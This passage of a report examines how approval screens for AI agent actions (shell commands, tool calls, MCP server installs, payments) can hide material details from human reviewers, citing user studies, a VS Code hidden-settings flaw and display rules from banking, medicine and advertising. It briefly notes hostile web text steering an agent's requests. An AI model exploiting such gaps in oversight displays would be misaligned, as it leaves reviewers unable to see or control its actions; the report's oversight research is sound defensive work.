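| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0: short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% |
| C1: exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% |
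| C2: instructions and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% |
| C3: same facts, with the consequence stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% |

Participants approved 37 fewer harmful requests with C3 than with C0. Of that reduction, 27 came from supplying the evidence (C0 to C2) and ten from organising it into a stated consequence (C2 to C3). The second gain is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that C3 lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with C2, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

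Reviewers took less time with C3 than with the full log, probably because they had less to piece together. The choice of display made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where participants approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Reviewers also refused more harmless requests when given more evidence. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful. At the study's rates, reviewers using C3 instead of C0 would approve about three fewer harmful requests and refuse about 58 more harmless ones. If each review took the median time, they would also spend nearly five more hours reviewing. A refusal may do little harm if the agent can explain its request and ask again. Both rates would probably change if harmful requests were this rare, because reviewers would have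 less reason to expect one.

Comparing C0 with C1 is the closest test of whether omitted text matters. Adding the exact arguments lowered harmful approvals by 11.7 percentage points, but the estimate is rough because only 20 people saw each display. Even if all the decisions were independent, a 95% interval would run from a rise of about one point to a drop of about 24. The estimate is probably less certain than that because the same people made repeated decisions.

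In about two-thirds of the harmful requests, as in the invoice example, the arguments alone did not reveal the violation. C1 may have helped more with the others, such as requests to send money to a forbidden recipient. C0 was a short description rather than a truncated command, so C0 and C1 differed in the kind of text as well as the amount.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Some developers carefully review the code their agents write but not all the actions they approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Just over half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be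 due to chance.

Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. A pull request does not show such actions, so reading the code closely cannot make up for approving them carelessly.

Approving without close review is sometimes reasonable, for instance when a developer has run the same test command all week, so Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. Their figures depend on people's memory of their own behaviour, and "at least one" of seven types is an easy condition to meet. They also didn't ask about allowlists, which determine how many requests a developer sees.

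Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may rely instead on watching the agent and interrupting it, which 57% said they did. This works better for a long task than for a single command that deletes something in a fraction of a second.

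Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives reviewers something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely to inspect diffs. The researchers only hypothesize that previewing an action's effects would improve decisions.

### Reviewers miss things in a complete display

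Showing people all the relevant text does not ensure that they catch a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent. Participants could read the full requirements and code, run the program with their own examples and question the agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

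Participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair, but a reviewer who spends only a few seconds on a command is unlikely to do better than these participants did.

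Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects participants resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The feedback may have helped, but practice could also explain the rise. Participants' confidence stayed almost the same, so a product that asked reviewers whether they felt sure would get little information about how well they had done.

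A complete record can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to supervise Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Participants also found the long list of steps and screenshots repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

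The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered questions about ten recorded runs more accurately and quickly with a visual layout of the agent's steps than with the ordinary terminal log. Both studies changed how the interface arranged information, but neither tested a display that cut text off.

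Even a command shown in full may not reveal what it does, as with the cleanup script described earlier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command in a sandbox first, showing an independent approver its effects, and undoing the command if the approver blocks it. For the cleanup script, those effects would include the files it deleted.

### Completeness still matters when people skim

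Despite these results, showing the complete text could still make a difference, because many reviewers say they read at least part of it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests and let them choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, 32% checked the named file and 25% focused on the command or title. About 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

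In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. People may overstate how carefully they read, and Anthropic's results suggest that many do. Reading selectively makes sense when most requests are harmless, but it works only if the display includes the part that reveals the risk.

The earlier example of a deletion flag at the end of a 3,000-character command shows how attention and truncation combine. Let *r* be the probability that a reviewer refuses the command when the flag is on screen, and assume they never refuse it otherwise. As before, *e* is the probability that they expand the prompt. The flag lies outside the 12-line window, so if the two are independent, the chance of catching it is

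*r* × *e*

If *r* is 0.136, the rate from Anthropic's experiment, and *e* is 0.1, reviewers would stop about 14 of 100 such commands with a full display and between one and two with the shortened one. A careful reviewer with an *r* of 0.8 would stop 80 with the full display and eight with the shortened one. Truncation removes nine-tenths of the catches in both cases, so it loses more of them when the reviewer is careful (72, compared with about 12 for the inattentive reviewer).

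Careful reviewers probably expand more prompts, which would reduce this effect. If everyone who would have refused the command also opened the full text, truncation would only add a click for them. But if the display doesn't show that text was cut, they would have no cue to open it.

No published experiment appears to have compared human reviewers who see an action in full with others who see the same action cut short. The nearest test is *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), which used a simulated reviewer. It let through 20% of the harmful actions when the display showed only the recipient and amount, and 6% when it showed the whole action. The researchers chose the probability that the simulated reviewer would overlook each kind of detail, so the result depends on their assumptions and does not measure how people behave.

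The researchers also tested 15 language models as automated reviewers. The models caught 30% of harmful requests when shown only the agent's description, and 98% when shown a display that trusted software had built from the actual call. They refused none of the harmless requests with the description and 16% with the display. In most of those refusals, the models objected to placeholder text in the test material, which a real message would not contain. The experiment replaced one account of the action with another instead of shortening the same text, so it did not test truncation directly.

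A version of Anthropic's experiment could fill the gap. Half the testers would see the dangerous part of a long command as soon as the prompt opened, and the other half would have to expand the prompt to see it. The vendor would record who expanded the prompt as well as who refused the command. The experiment would also need long, harmless commands, because some testers might refuse any command that looked too long to read.

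## Display rules in payments, medicine and advertising

Banks, hospitals and advertisers had to decide what a screen must show long before people began reviewing the actions of AI agents. Some of their rules require a short, fixed list of fields, such as the amount and payee of a payment, while others require everything the reader needs to make the decision, however much space it takes.

### Payments

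When a bank customer in the EU pays someone online, the bank must normally confirm the customer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. This check produces a single-use authentication code. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to tie the code to both so that changing either one invalidates the code. This requirement is known as dynamic linking.

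If a customer approves a payment of €250 to a plumber and malicious software then raises the amount to €2,500 or changes the payee, the code no longer matches and the bank must reject it. The rule exists because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. It also requires banks to protect the integrity of the information on the payer's screen, whereas the snapshot designs for agents described earlier protect only the stored call.

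Banks must document and test these measures. Independent auditors then examine them, and regulators can demand the full audit report. A bank that skips the identity check for payments it considers low-risk must also keep its fraud rate at or below a reference level.

A bank may also skip the check for a remote payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The same applies to later payments in a series with the same payee and amount, and to payments to payees on the customer's trusted list, though the customer has to pass the check to change that list. These exemptions work like the standing permissions that users give agents, but all except the trusted list limit the amount or number of payments, which an "always allow" button often doesn't do.

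The rule is less precise about the payee than about the amount. In *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the European Banking Authority (EBA) considered security devices that accept only digits and so can't process a full account number containing letters. It answered that the code could include a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, if the bank still met the requirements of Article 5. The EBA also accepts that the code need not come from the payer's own device, so a bank could keep the link between code and payee on its server. The regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee. A name is easy to read but may belong to several people, while an account number is exact but few payers would recognise it.

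Batches are harder to protect. When a payer approves several payments together, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees. Suppose a company approves €9,000 for a builder and €1,000 for a cleaner, and someone swaps the amounts. The total and the payees are unchanged, so a code based only on them would still match. The bank's separate duty to protect the payment details may prevent the swap, but the batch rule alone would not. The regulation is also not entirely clear about what the screen must show, and someone asked in the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* whether the payer has to be aware of every payee.

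Dynamic linking cannot protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay. The screen shows the correct amount and payee, the code matches, and the customer approves.

### Readable signing in cryptocurrency

The owner of a cryptocurrency account authorises a transaction by signing it with a secret key, usually through an app or device called a wallet. There is normally no bank to reverse a mistake. QuickNode's *What is ERC-7730?* gives the guiding principle as "What You See Is What You Sign".

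This is harder than showing an amount and a payee. Many transactions on the Ethereum blockchain call smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. A signature might send tokens, allow someone else to spend them, or transfer ownership of a contract. Wallets often show such requests in a form that the Ethereum Foundation (2026) describes as accurate but hard to interpret without technical expertise.

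EIP-712, an older standard, organises a message into named fields that a wallet can display. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a file that also specifies how the wallet should present those fields. The contract's developers can use it to describe an action's purpose and the format of its values. In one example from the proposal, the wallet converts a stored whole number into the right amount and adds the token's symbol. For a token with six decimal places, 2500000 would appear as 2.5 followed by the symbol. A reviewer who saw only the stored number could misjudge the amount by a factor of a million.

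ERC-7730 is still a draft, and no regulator requires wallets to use it. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* acknowledges that it will be hard to cover millions of contracts and dozens of wallets with different needs.

The file must also be trustworthy, because a false description would produce a clear but misleading screen. In *EIP-7730*, a discussion thread about the standard, one participant proposed that a wallet show the readable version only if a party the wallet trusts has vouched for the file. Another replied that two states, valid and not valid, were not always enough, and suggested a third for "removed - malicious". Without it, the wallet could not distinguish a contract that nobody had described from one known to be dangerous.

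The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows what can happen when signers rely on a false screen. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit used a wallet that required several people to approve a transaction. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, employees approving a routine transfer saw what appeared to be a legitimate transaction to the intended destination. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* reports that Bybit's chief executive said all the signers had seen the correct address. But their signatures authorised a different transaction, which sent about 400,000 units of Ethereum's currency to the thieves.

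Bybit brought in two outside security firms, which found no sign of a breach in Bybit's systems. The firms concluded that the attackers had gained access to the systems of Safe, which provided the wallet. The FBI warned that the thieves were moving quickly and had already spread some of the assets across thousands of addresses.

Requiring several signers protects against individual mistakes only if the signers don't all make the same one. If three people each had a one-in-ten chance of missing a bad transaction, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 times. When they rely on the same false screen, their errors are no longer independent, and adding a fourth signer would hardly help. Bybit's display was wrong rather than truncated. Checking on a separate device could help, but only if it shows the real transaction in a form the signer can understand.

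### Medicines and patients

A medication order has more essential fields than a payment. A nurse may need the drug's name, strength, form, dose, route into the body and frequency, and an error in any of them can harm the patient. *Medication Line*, NHS Connecting for Health's 2008 guidance for hospital software in England, therefore tells designers not to truncate drug names, and to wrap the rest of the order onto another line if necessary rather than cut it.

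An example in the guidance shows an entry for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, cut off at "solution for in". A reader could complete the last word as "injection" or "infusion". Another rule forbids showing part of an entry alone if its meaning depends on a part that is off screen. The rule doesn't rely on a list of important fields, so it also suits the earlier `find` command, whose meaning seemed different when `-delete` was cut off.

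The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, revised its recommendations in August 2025. Its *Guidelines for Safe Electronic Communication of Medication Information* (2025) recommends that menus show a drug's name, strength and form together, without sideways scrolling or hovering. Its example lists tablets of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in strengths of 10, 20 and 40 mg. If a menu cut the last five characters from each entry, the three would look identical.

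Wrapping text onto a second line can also mislead readers. ISMP warns against layouts that put the drug's name and available strength on one line and the patient's dose on the next, perhaps because a hurried reader could mistake the strength for the dose. It also says every medication name should stay on one line, while NHS Connecting for Health allows a very long name to wrap between words. Both try to keep related information together, and the NHS guidance forbids line breaks between a label and its value.

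ISMP also considers what happens when people skip words. It prefers "IV use only" (for use in a vein) to "Not for intrathecal use", which warns against injection into the fluid around the spinal cord. If a reader missed "Not", or a display cut it off, the warning would appear to mean the opposite. Approval prompts can avoid this risk by stating what an action will do instead of what it won't.

Clinicians also need to know which patient an order belongs to. ISMP recommends that at least two patient identifiers stay in the same place on the screen while the user scrolls. A design standard from NWIS, the former IT service of the NHS in Wales, allows software to shorten a first name that doesn't fit, but the screen must still show the last name, first initial, title, NHS number and date of birth.

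Other parts of the NHS guidance allow more shortening. The Health and Social Care Information Centre's *Truncation of Clinical Terms* (2009) covers coded clinical terms and how users can reach their full text, but generally excludes medications, patient names and dates. For long lists, the Centre's *Medications List* (2013) describes a scroll bar that shows users that some items are out of view. ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024) bans shortened drug names but allows them for some products with several ingredients when the software's name field is too small. This exception is practical, but it means an old technical limit determines what a clinician sees.

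The evidence behind these rules comes mainly from reported errors. ISMP notes that clinicians have read "nitro" as either nitroglycerin or nitroprusside. It also recommends typing at least five letters when searching for a drug, because shorter entries brought up similar names together and led people to select the wrong one (reported in *ISMP calls for standardization of drug names to prevent selection errors*, Healthcare Purchasing News). The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2016) also explains each of its display recommendations with examples of errors in handwritten and electronic prescriptions.

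These cases show that people confuse partial names, but not how often truncation causes harm. NHS Connecting for Health cites incident reports from January 2005 to June 2006, in which 59.3% of medication incidents concerned giving the medicine, 17.8% preparing or dispensing it, and 15.7% prescribing it. Common errors included the wrong dose, strength or medicine. A truncated display could contribute to any of these errors, but the figures don't separate truncation from poor handwriting, tiredness or a mix-up between bottles.

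Enforcement is weaker in medicine than in payments. ISMP publishes recommendations but cannot fine software companies. The NHS guidance labelled some points mandatory and came with a log of known hazards, but NHS Connecting for Health, which issued it, closed in 2013. The guidance survives partly through the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *National guidelines for on screen display of medicines information*, which draws on the NHS work and recommends displaying full medicine names.

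### Disclosures in advertising

The FTC's test for advertising is broader than a list of fields. If an advertisement would mislead people without a certain fact, the advertiser must disclose that fact clearly. The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), staff guidance that replaced a 2000 version, explains how to do this on websites and phones. According to the guidance, the ultimate test is whether the information is "actually conveyed to consumers", not the font size or the disclosure's position on the page.

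FTC staff prefer designs that don't require scrolling. If scrolling is necessary, the page should give readers a reason to continue, such as "see below for important information on restocking fees". A vague "details below" is not enough. Scroll bars are not enough either, because many people don't look at them and some devices don't show them. Staff also advise against leaving blank space above a disclosure. Ideally, customers should not be able to complete a purchase without scrolling through the disclosure.

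The FTC applies similar standards to links. Readers can't tell from a label such as "more information" or "fine print" why they should click. Facts integral to the advertiser's claim, especially costs and serious health risks, should not be behind a link even if it is well labelled. One mock advertisement promotes a cooler for keeping food cold on road trips and puts a warning behind a link labelled "Important Health Information". The warning belongs next to the claim because the cooler may not prevent bacteria from growing in a hot car.

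By this standard, Zed's label "1 more line" is only partly adequate, because it shows the reviewer how much text is hidden but not that the hidden line stops running processes.

The guidance also suggests that advertisers measure how often people click a link. If few do, the advertisers need another way to convey the information. Developers of agent software could likewise measure how often reviewers expand a prompt, and use that measured rate instead of the assumed value of *e* in the earlier formula.

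Advertisers have to make necessary disclosures work on the device people are using, including those with small screens. FTC staff say a disclosure in a long line that doesn't wrap to fit the screen is unlikely to be adequate, and they warn that hovering may not work on a phone. In another mock advertisement, a security camera's monthly fee appears in a side column, where a phone user who zooms in on the camera's price would probably miss it.

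If an advertiser cannot make a disclosure clear, it should change the claim so that it no longer needs one. If it cannot do that either, it should not run the advertisement. If a platform has no room for clear disclosures, advertisers should not use it for advertisements that need them. The FTC had already taken this position on television advertisements in 1970.

The guidance is not law and doesn't protect a company that follows it. It permits disclosures behind links only under certain conditions, but some companies were wrongly citing it to justify hiding disclosures there. Partly for that reason, FTC staff have asked the public how to modernise it. No replacement appears to have followed.

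The FTC enforces the underlying ban on deception by suing companies, which can take years. It filed a complaint against the payments company FleetCor in December 2019, partly over hidden fees. Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026) reports that the case settled for $100 million nearly seven years later. In a 2026 case, the FTC alleged that Publishing.com had promised refunds with "no questions asked" but often buried extra conditions in fine print or long terms of service. The company and its two principals agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to Mondaq's *The Ad Standard* (2026).

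Companies also get little certainty in advance. The FTC's consumer protection staff now answer some questions about ambiguous rules, but they won't decide whether a particular disclosure is "clear and conspicuous" (Legal 500, *New FTC Rule Guidance Program Offers Businesses Answers—and Risks*, 2026). An auditor can check fairly easily whether a bank's screen shows an amount, but determining whether readers understood a disclosure takes judgement and evidence.

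### A fixed list or the whole content

| Field | What has to stay visible | What happens if it doesn't fit | Who enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU payments | The amount and the payee | The regulation makes no exception for small screens | Independent auditors and regulators |
| Cryptocurrency (ERC-7730) | The fields that a description file selects | The draft leaves the choice to wallets | Nobody; adoption is voluntary |
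| Medicine | The whole medication entry and enough detail to identify the patient | The text wraps onto more lines | Mostly the organisations that adopt the guidance |
| US advertising | Any fact needed to prevent deception | The advertiser changes the claim or drops the advertisement | The FTC, through lawsuits |

A fixed list needs less from a display than the earlier definition of completeness. Let *m*(*a*) be the material facts about an action *a*, with *d*(*a*) again the text on the screen. The reviewer has enough to decide if, for any actions *a* and *b*,

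if *d*(*a*) = *d*(*b*), then *m*(*a*) = *m*(*b*)

It is acceptable for two different actions to look the same on screen if they differ only in ways that don't matter to the reviewer. EU lawmakers were able to apply this approach to payments by deciding once what *m* contains for all payments, because nearly every payer cares about the amount and the payee.

The same approach suits agent tools with a narrow purpose. A refund tool, for example, could always show the amount, the customer and the order number. The approach works less well when a field can be long. A list of email recipients may contain 200 addresses, and showing only the number of recipients has the same weakness as authenticating only the total of a batch of payments.

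ERC-7730 offers a way to extend fixed lists to many tools, in which each tool's developers would specify which arguments to display. The developers know the tool better than the company that builds the approval screen, but they may overlook a risk or have a reason to hide one. The company would therefore need to check their descriptions before relying on them.

No list of fields can cover a shell command or a code change, because the material fact could be a flag, a file path, the order of two steps or something nobody anticipated. For these actions, the NHS rule against showing part of an entry without the parts that give it meaning is a better model than the payment rule. The simplest way to follow the NHS rule is to show everything, but the guidance is meant for entries of a few lines, and a 3,000-character command fills 38 lines.

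The FTC says that content that can't be presented clearly in the available space should be changed or withheld. A hospital can't easily do this with an urgent prescription, because the delay could harm the patient. But most agent actions can wait while the agent breaks them into smaller steps or the reviewer moves from a phone to a larger screen.

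## Display rules for AI approval screens

Few documents about AI agents are as specific as the FTC's guidance for advertisers. Most call for developers to get a person's approval without specifying how much of the action the person should see. The clearest exception is a rule in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, but the rule covers only one kind of approval.

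In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending a message. A client is the part of an AI application that connects to the server and calls its tools. Developers download MCP's main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), so the standard's wording could affect many approval screens.

### Installing a server with one click

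Some servers run on the user's computer, and the client starts them by running a command. Code editors such as Microsoft's VS Code let users add a server by clicking a link on a web page. The link supplies the command, so a stranger may have written it.

In older versions of VS Code, clicking "Install Server" added an MCP server to the editor's settings and, if the server was local, immediately ran its command. *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt*, on den.dev, explains that users had no chance to read the command first, so an accidental click on a hostile link could run hostile code. VS Code then added a dialog that shows the command and waits for the user to confirm the installation. Den Delimarsky, who writes the blog, praised the change because a small extra step could prevent a lot of harm.

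Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed requiring such a dialog in every client that offers one-click installation of local servers. The proposal, known as SEP-1024, has final status in the Model Context Protocol's official index. Before running an installation command, the client must show "the exact command that will be executed, without truncation", with all arguments and parameters, and warn that the operation may be dangerous. The user must be able to cancel, and the client must not continue unless the user approves with a deliberate action, such as clicking a button.

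SEP-1024's rule has no exception for small screens. A client that can't display the whole command can't meet the condition for running it, so it must refuse to run it, although the document doesn't use that wording.

It is less clear whether a scrolling box satisfies the rule. A developer could reasonably claim that a 12-line box containing a full 3,000-character command doesn't truncate it, but a user who didn't scroll would see less than a third of the command. SEP-1024 also doesn't mention invisible characters.

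Even when an approval screen shows a complete command, the user may learn very little about what it will run. Many local servers are started with `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages, followed by a package name. The command doesn't show the code inside the package, and if it doesn't specify a version, that code can change after the user approves it. The remaining risks Delimarsky lists include commands that only appear legitimate and users who approve harmful commands despite the warning.

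The compulsory warning may not help much, because it appears for safe and unsafe servers alike. Delimarsky himself notes on his blog that Windows users have long clicked through warnings about unsigned programs. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance repeats the rule against truncation and, more usefully, recommends highlighting dangerous parts of a command, such as a request for administrator rights or a forced deletion. A highlight that appears only when a command contains something dangerous gives the user a reason to look at that part. The guidance also recommends running servers in a sandbox, which would limit the damage when a user approves the wrong one. Delimarsky expects sandboxes to improve security the most, though he thinks they will be hard to provide across operating systems.

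### Settings missing from VS Code's dialog

VS Code's dialog omitted information that the rule does not clearly cover. Luz (2026) reported in *Envade* that the dialog showed five fields of a server's configuration, while VS Code saved five more that the user never saw. The hidden fields included environment variables, which are settings a program inherits when it starts, and HTTP headers, which accompany a client's requests to an online server.

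The hidden environment variables and headers can both affect what the user is approving. Environment variables can make a program run other code before its own, so a familiar command could do something the user had not agreed to. Headers can contain login details. If a server were installed with someone else's login, it would work in that person's account, and they could read the documents and questions that the user's agent sent to it. VS Code stored the hidden settings with the project, so they remained after a restart.

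Luz works for Oasis Security, which sells software that controls what AI agents can access, but Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the flaw. Microsoft lists versions before 1.119.1 as affected and classifies the flaw as "session fixation", an attack in which the victim unknowingly uses a session the attacker set up. That label fits the hidden login details better than it fits the incomplete dialog that made both attacks possible.

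Whether the old dialog broke SEP-1024 depends on what "parameters" means. If it means only the values typed after the command, the dialog could show them all. If it includes every setting that affects how the server runs, the dialog did not show them all and broke the rule. Either way, the display was incomplete under the earlier definition, because two installations with different environment variables looked the same on screen.

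VS Code now shows the environment variables, the headers and the name of any file that supplies further variables, though the name doesn't reveal the variables in that file. Luz does not include the other two hidden fields in the fix. One of them, `cwd`, sets the working directory.

A rule requiring the client to show every setting it is about to save would have covered all ten fields. It would also cover fields that VS Code adds later, without the updates that a list of specific fields would need. Cursor already showed environment variables and warned users when a configuration came from an outside source, so fuller dialogs were practical before Microsoft's fix.

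### Ordinary tool calls

Once the user has installed a server, the rules become weaker. Under the security recommendations in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the protocol, clients "SHOULD" show tool inputs to the user before calling the server, to avoid accidental or malicious data leaks. They should also ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. The recommendation to show inputs doesn't mention length, so a client that shows only the first 80 characters of an input could claim to follow it.

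The Model Context Protocol follows a common convention for technical standards in which "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reasons. Its official site also states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But that "must" is in lower case, and according to the same page, the key words have their special meaning only in capitals and the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles. A developer who read only the sentence about consent could easily think the standard was stricter than it is.

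The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol had the same sentence about consent. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists later changes to matters such as how clients and servers exchange messages, but none concerns the display of tool inputs.

A practical reason to be stricter about installations is that people install servers occasionally but may approve tool calls all day. At the reading speed used earlier, a 3,000-character command takes two minutes to read. That is bearable for a single installation, but reading 100 calls of that length in a day would take more than three hours. Most calls are shorter, and many carry little risk. Requiring a prompt for every low-risk call, such as a weather lookup, would probably teach users to approve without reading.

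But the difference in wording depends on how a command arrives rather than on what it does. Suppose a server offers a tool that runs shell commands. If a one-click link contains a long command that ends with a deletion, the client must show all of it. If an agent passes the same command to the shell tool, the client should show it, but no rule prevents the client from cutting off the end. The second case may be just as dangerous, because hostile text in a web page or document can influence what the agent asks for.

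A stricter rule could apply only to calls that a client asks the user to approve. Clients could still run weather lookups without a prompt, but a prompt for a shell command or a payment would have to make the whole input available. The rule would change what existing prompts contain without adding new ones.

### Amazon's guidance for designers

Amazon Web Services publishes more detailed advice in its Cloudscape Design System, a collection of components and patterns for building web pages. *User authorized actions* (2025, last updated in September 2026) covers requests by AI agents to use tools, run commands and take other consequential actions.

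For commands, the advice is close to the installation rule in SEP-1024. A command shorter than about 40 characters goes in the dialog title, as in "Allow npm test?" A longer one gets the title "Allow this command?", with the complete command in a code block underneath, followed by an explanation. The earlier `find build -type f -delete` has 26 characters, so it would appear in the title with its deletion flag. Amazon's three-line example of a long command reads error messages from a log. The guidance doesn't specify a maximum height for the code block or how to display a command that fills 38 lines.

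For tool calls, the title contains the tool's name, and parameters can go in an expandable section to keep the dialog compact. In Amazon's example, an agent is about to call a tool named `list_pull_requests`. The visible description names the code repository the tool will read and explains that the tool changes nothing. The collapsed details mostly repeat this in technical form, so a user who leaves them closed misses very little.

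The same layout would be risky for the earlier email with sales figures. The title could be "Allow send_email?" and the description "Sends an email from your account", with the eleven addresses in the expandable section. Both visible lines would be true, but the reviewer would have to click to see the supplier's address. Cloudscape describes the visible text as a short explanation of what the tool or command does, so a general description of the tool would be enough. The guidance doesn't require the description to include the most important argument.

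The layout also shows equivalent actions differently. The folder's name is visible if the agent deletes build files with a shell command, but it could be in the collapsed section if the agent uses a tool called `delete_files`. A designer could avoid this by choosing a few arguments to keep visible for each tool, such as the folder for a deletion and the recipients for an email.

The party that supplies a tool often writes its description too. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients are not supposed to trust information about a tool's behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. A dialog that shows the supplier's description but hides the real arguments behind a click makes the less reliable text more prominent. The application can avoid this by building the visible description from the arguments.

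Amazon's guidance is better on actions that a developer has recognised as serious. For a single consequential step, such as releasing a new version of a service, the example shows the service, version and destination without a click. For an irreversible action, the dialog lists the affected resources in a warning or asks the user to type a confirmation. Under Cloudscape's guidelines, designers should also avoid preselecting the approval button for risky operations, because a stray press of Enter could approve one. If the user never answers, the agent should cancel the request and report that nothing happened.

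These patterns would cover the email and the deletion if the developer classified both as consequential. Collapsed arguments are mainly a problem when a tool seems routine but an occasional call is consequential. For example, a calendar tool might move a lunch in one call and cancel a board meeting in another. The developer therefore has to choose the layout for each call based on its arguments, rather than once per tool.

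Cloudscape's dialog also lets the user allow a tool always or for the rest of the conversation. A user who chose either option for `send_email` after seeing only its name would have approved messages to recipients the agent had not yet chosen.

### Payments by agents, and general security advice

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, covers purchases that an agent makes for a user. In its first version, if the user is present, the agent sends them to a "trusted device surface" to confirm the final cart, and their device then signs the purchase. This is close to the EU's rule for bank payments, because the signature ties the approval to particular details.

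A signature ties the user's approval to a specific cart, but it doesn't ensure that the screen showed the whole cart. If a cart contains 60 groceries and a phone shows eight of them, the signature also covers the other 52. The user could check the total and still miss an item that the agent had added by mistake. When the user is absent, the protocol relies on instructions the user signed in advance. These set conditions for a purchase, such as a price limit, and the user may not see the final cart before the agent pays.

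OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the main risks in applications built on language models. The term means that an application can do more than it should. OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before the application takes them. For example, an application that writes social media posts should ask the user before it publishes one. The entry has no guidance on how much of the post the user should see, so an approval screen that showed only the first two lines of a long post would meet the recommendation.

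OpenAI and Anthropic largely leave the approval screen to developers who use their toolkits. Anthropic's toolkit gives developers the full tool input to display. OpenAI's sample approval prompt for `cancel_order` omits the order number, so it would not meet MCP's recommendation to show tool inputs. Developers often start from sample code, so adding the arguments to that prompt could improve more approval screens than more written guidance would.

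### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. Providers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

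None of this mentions truncation, but a badly shortened display could break the rule. Suppose an agent proposes to reject 200 job applicants, and the approval screen shows ten names and a button that confirms all the rejections. The recruiter can technically override each decision, but sees no information about 190 of them. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee the system effectively through that screen. The provider might reply that the recruiter could open the full list, and Article 14 does not specify how easy that must be.

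The article does not cover most of the approval prompts in this report. An agent that runs tests or edits a programmer's files is not high-risk merely because it can cause damage. The law could cover the same agent if a company used it for a listed purpose, such as ranking job candidates.

The EU has also postponed the obligations. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a change to the law, which took effect that month, moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the relevant date, a company that hides most of a high-risk decision from its reviewer does not break Article 14, though other laws may apply.

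### Who checks the screens

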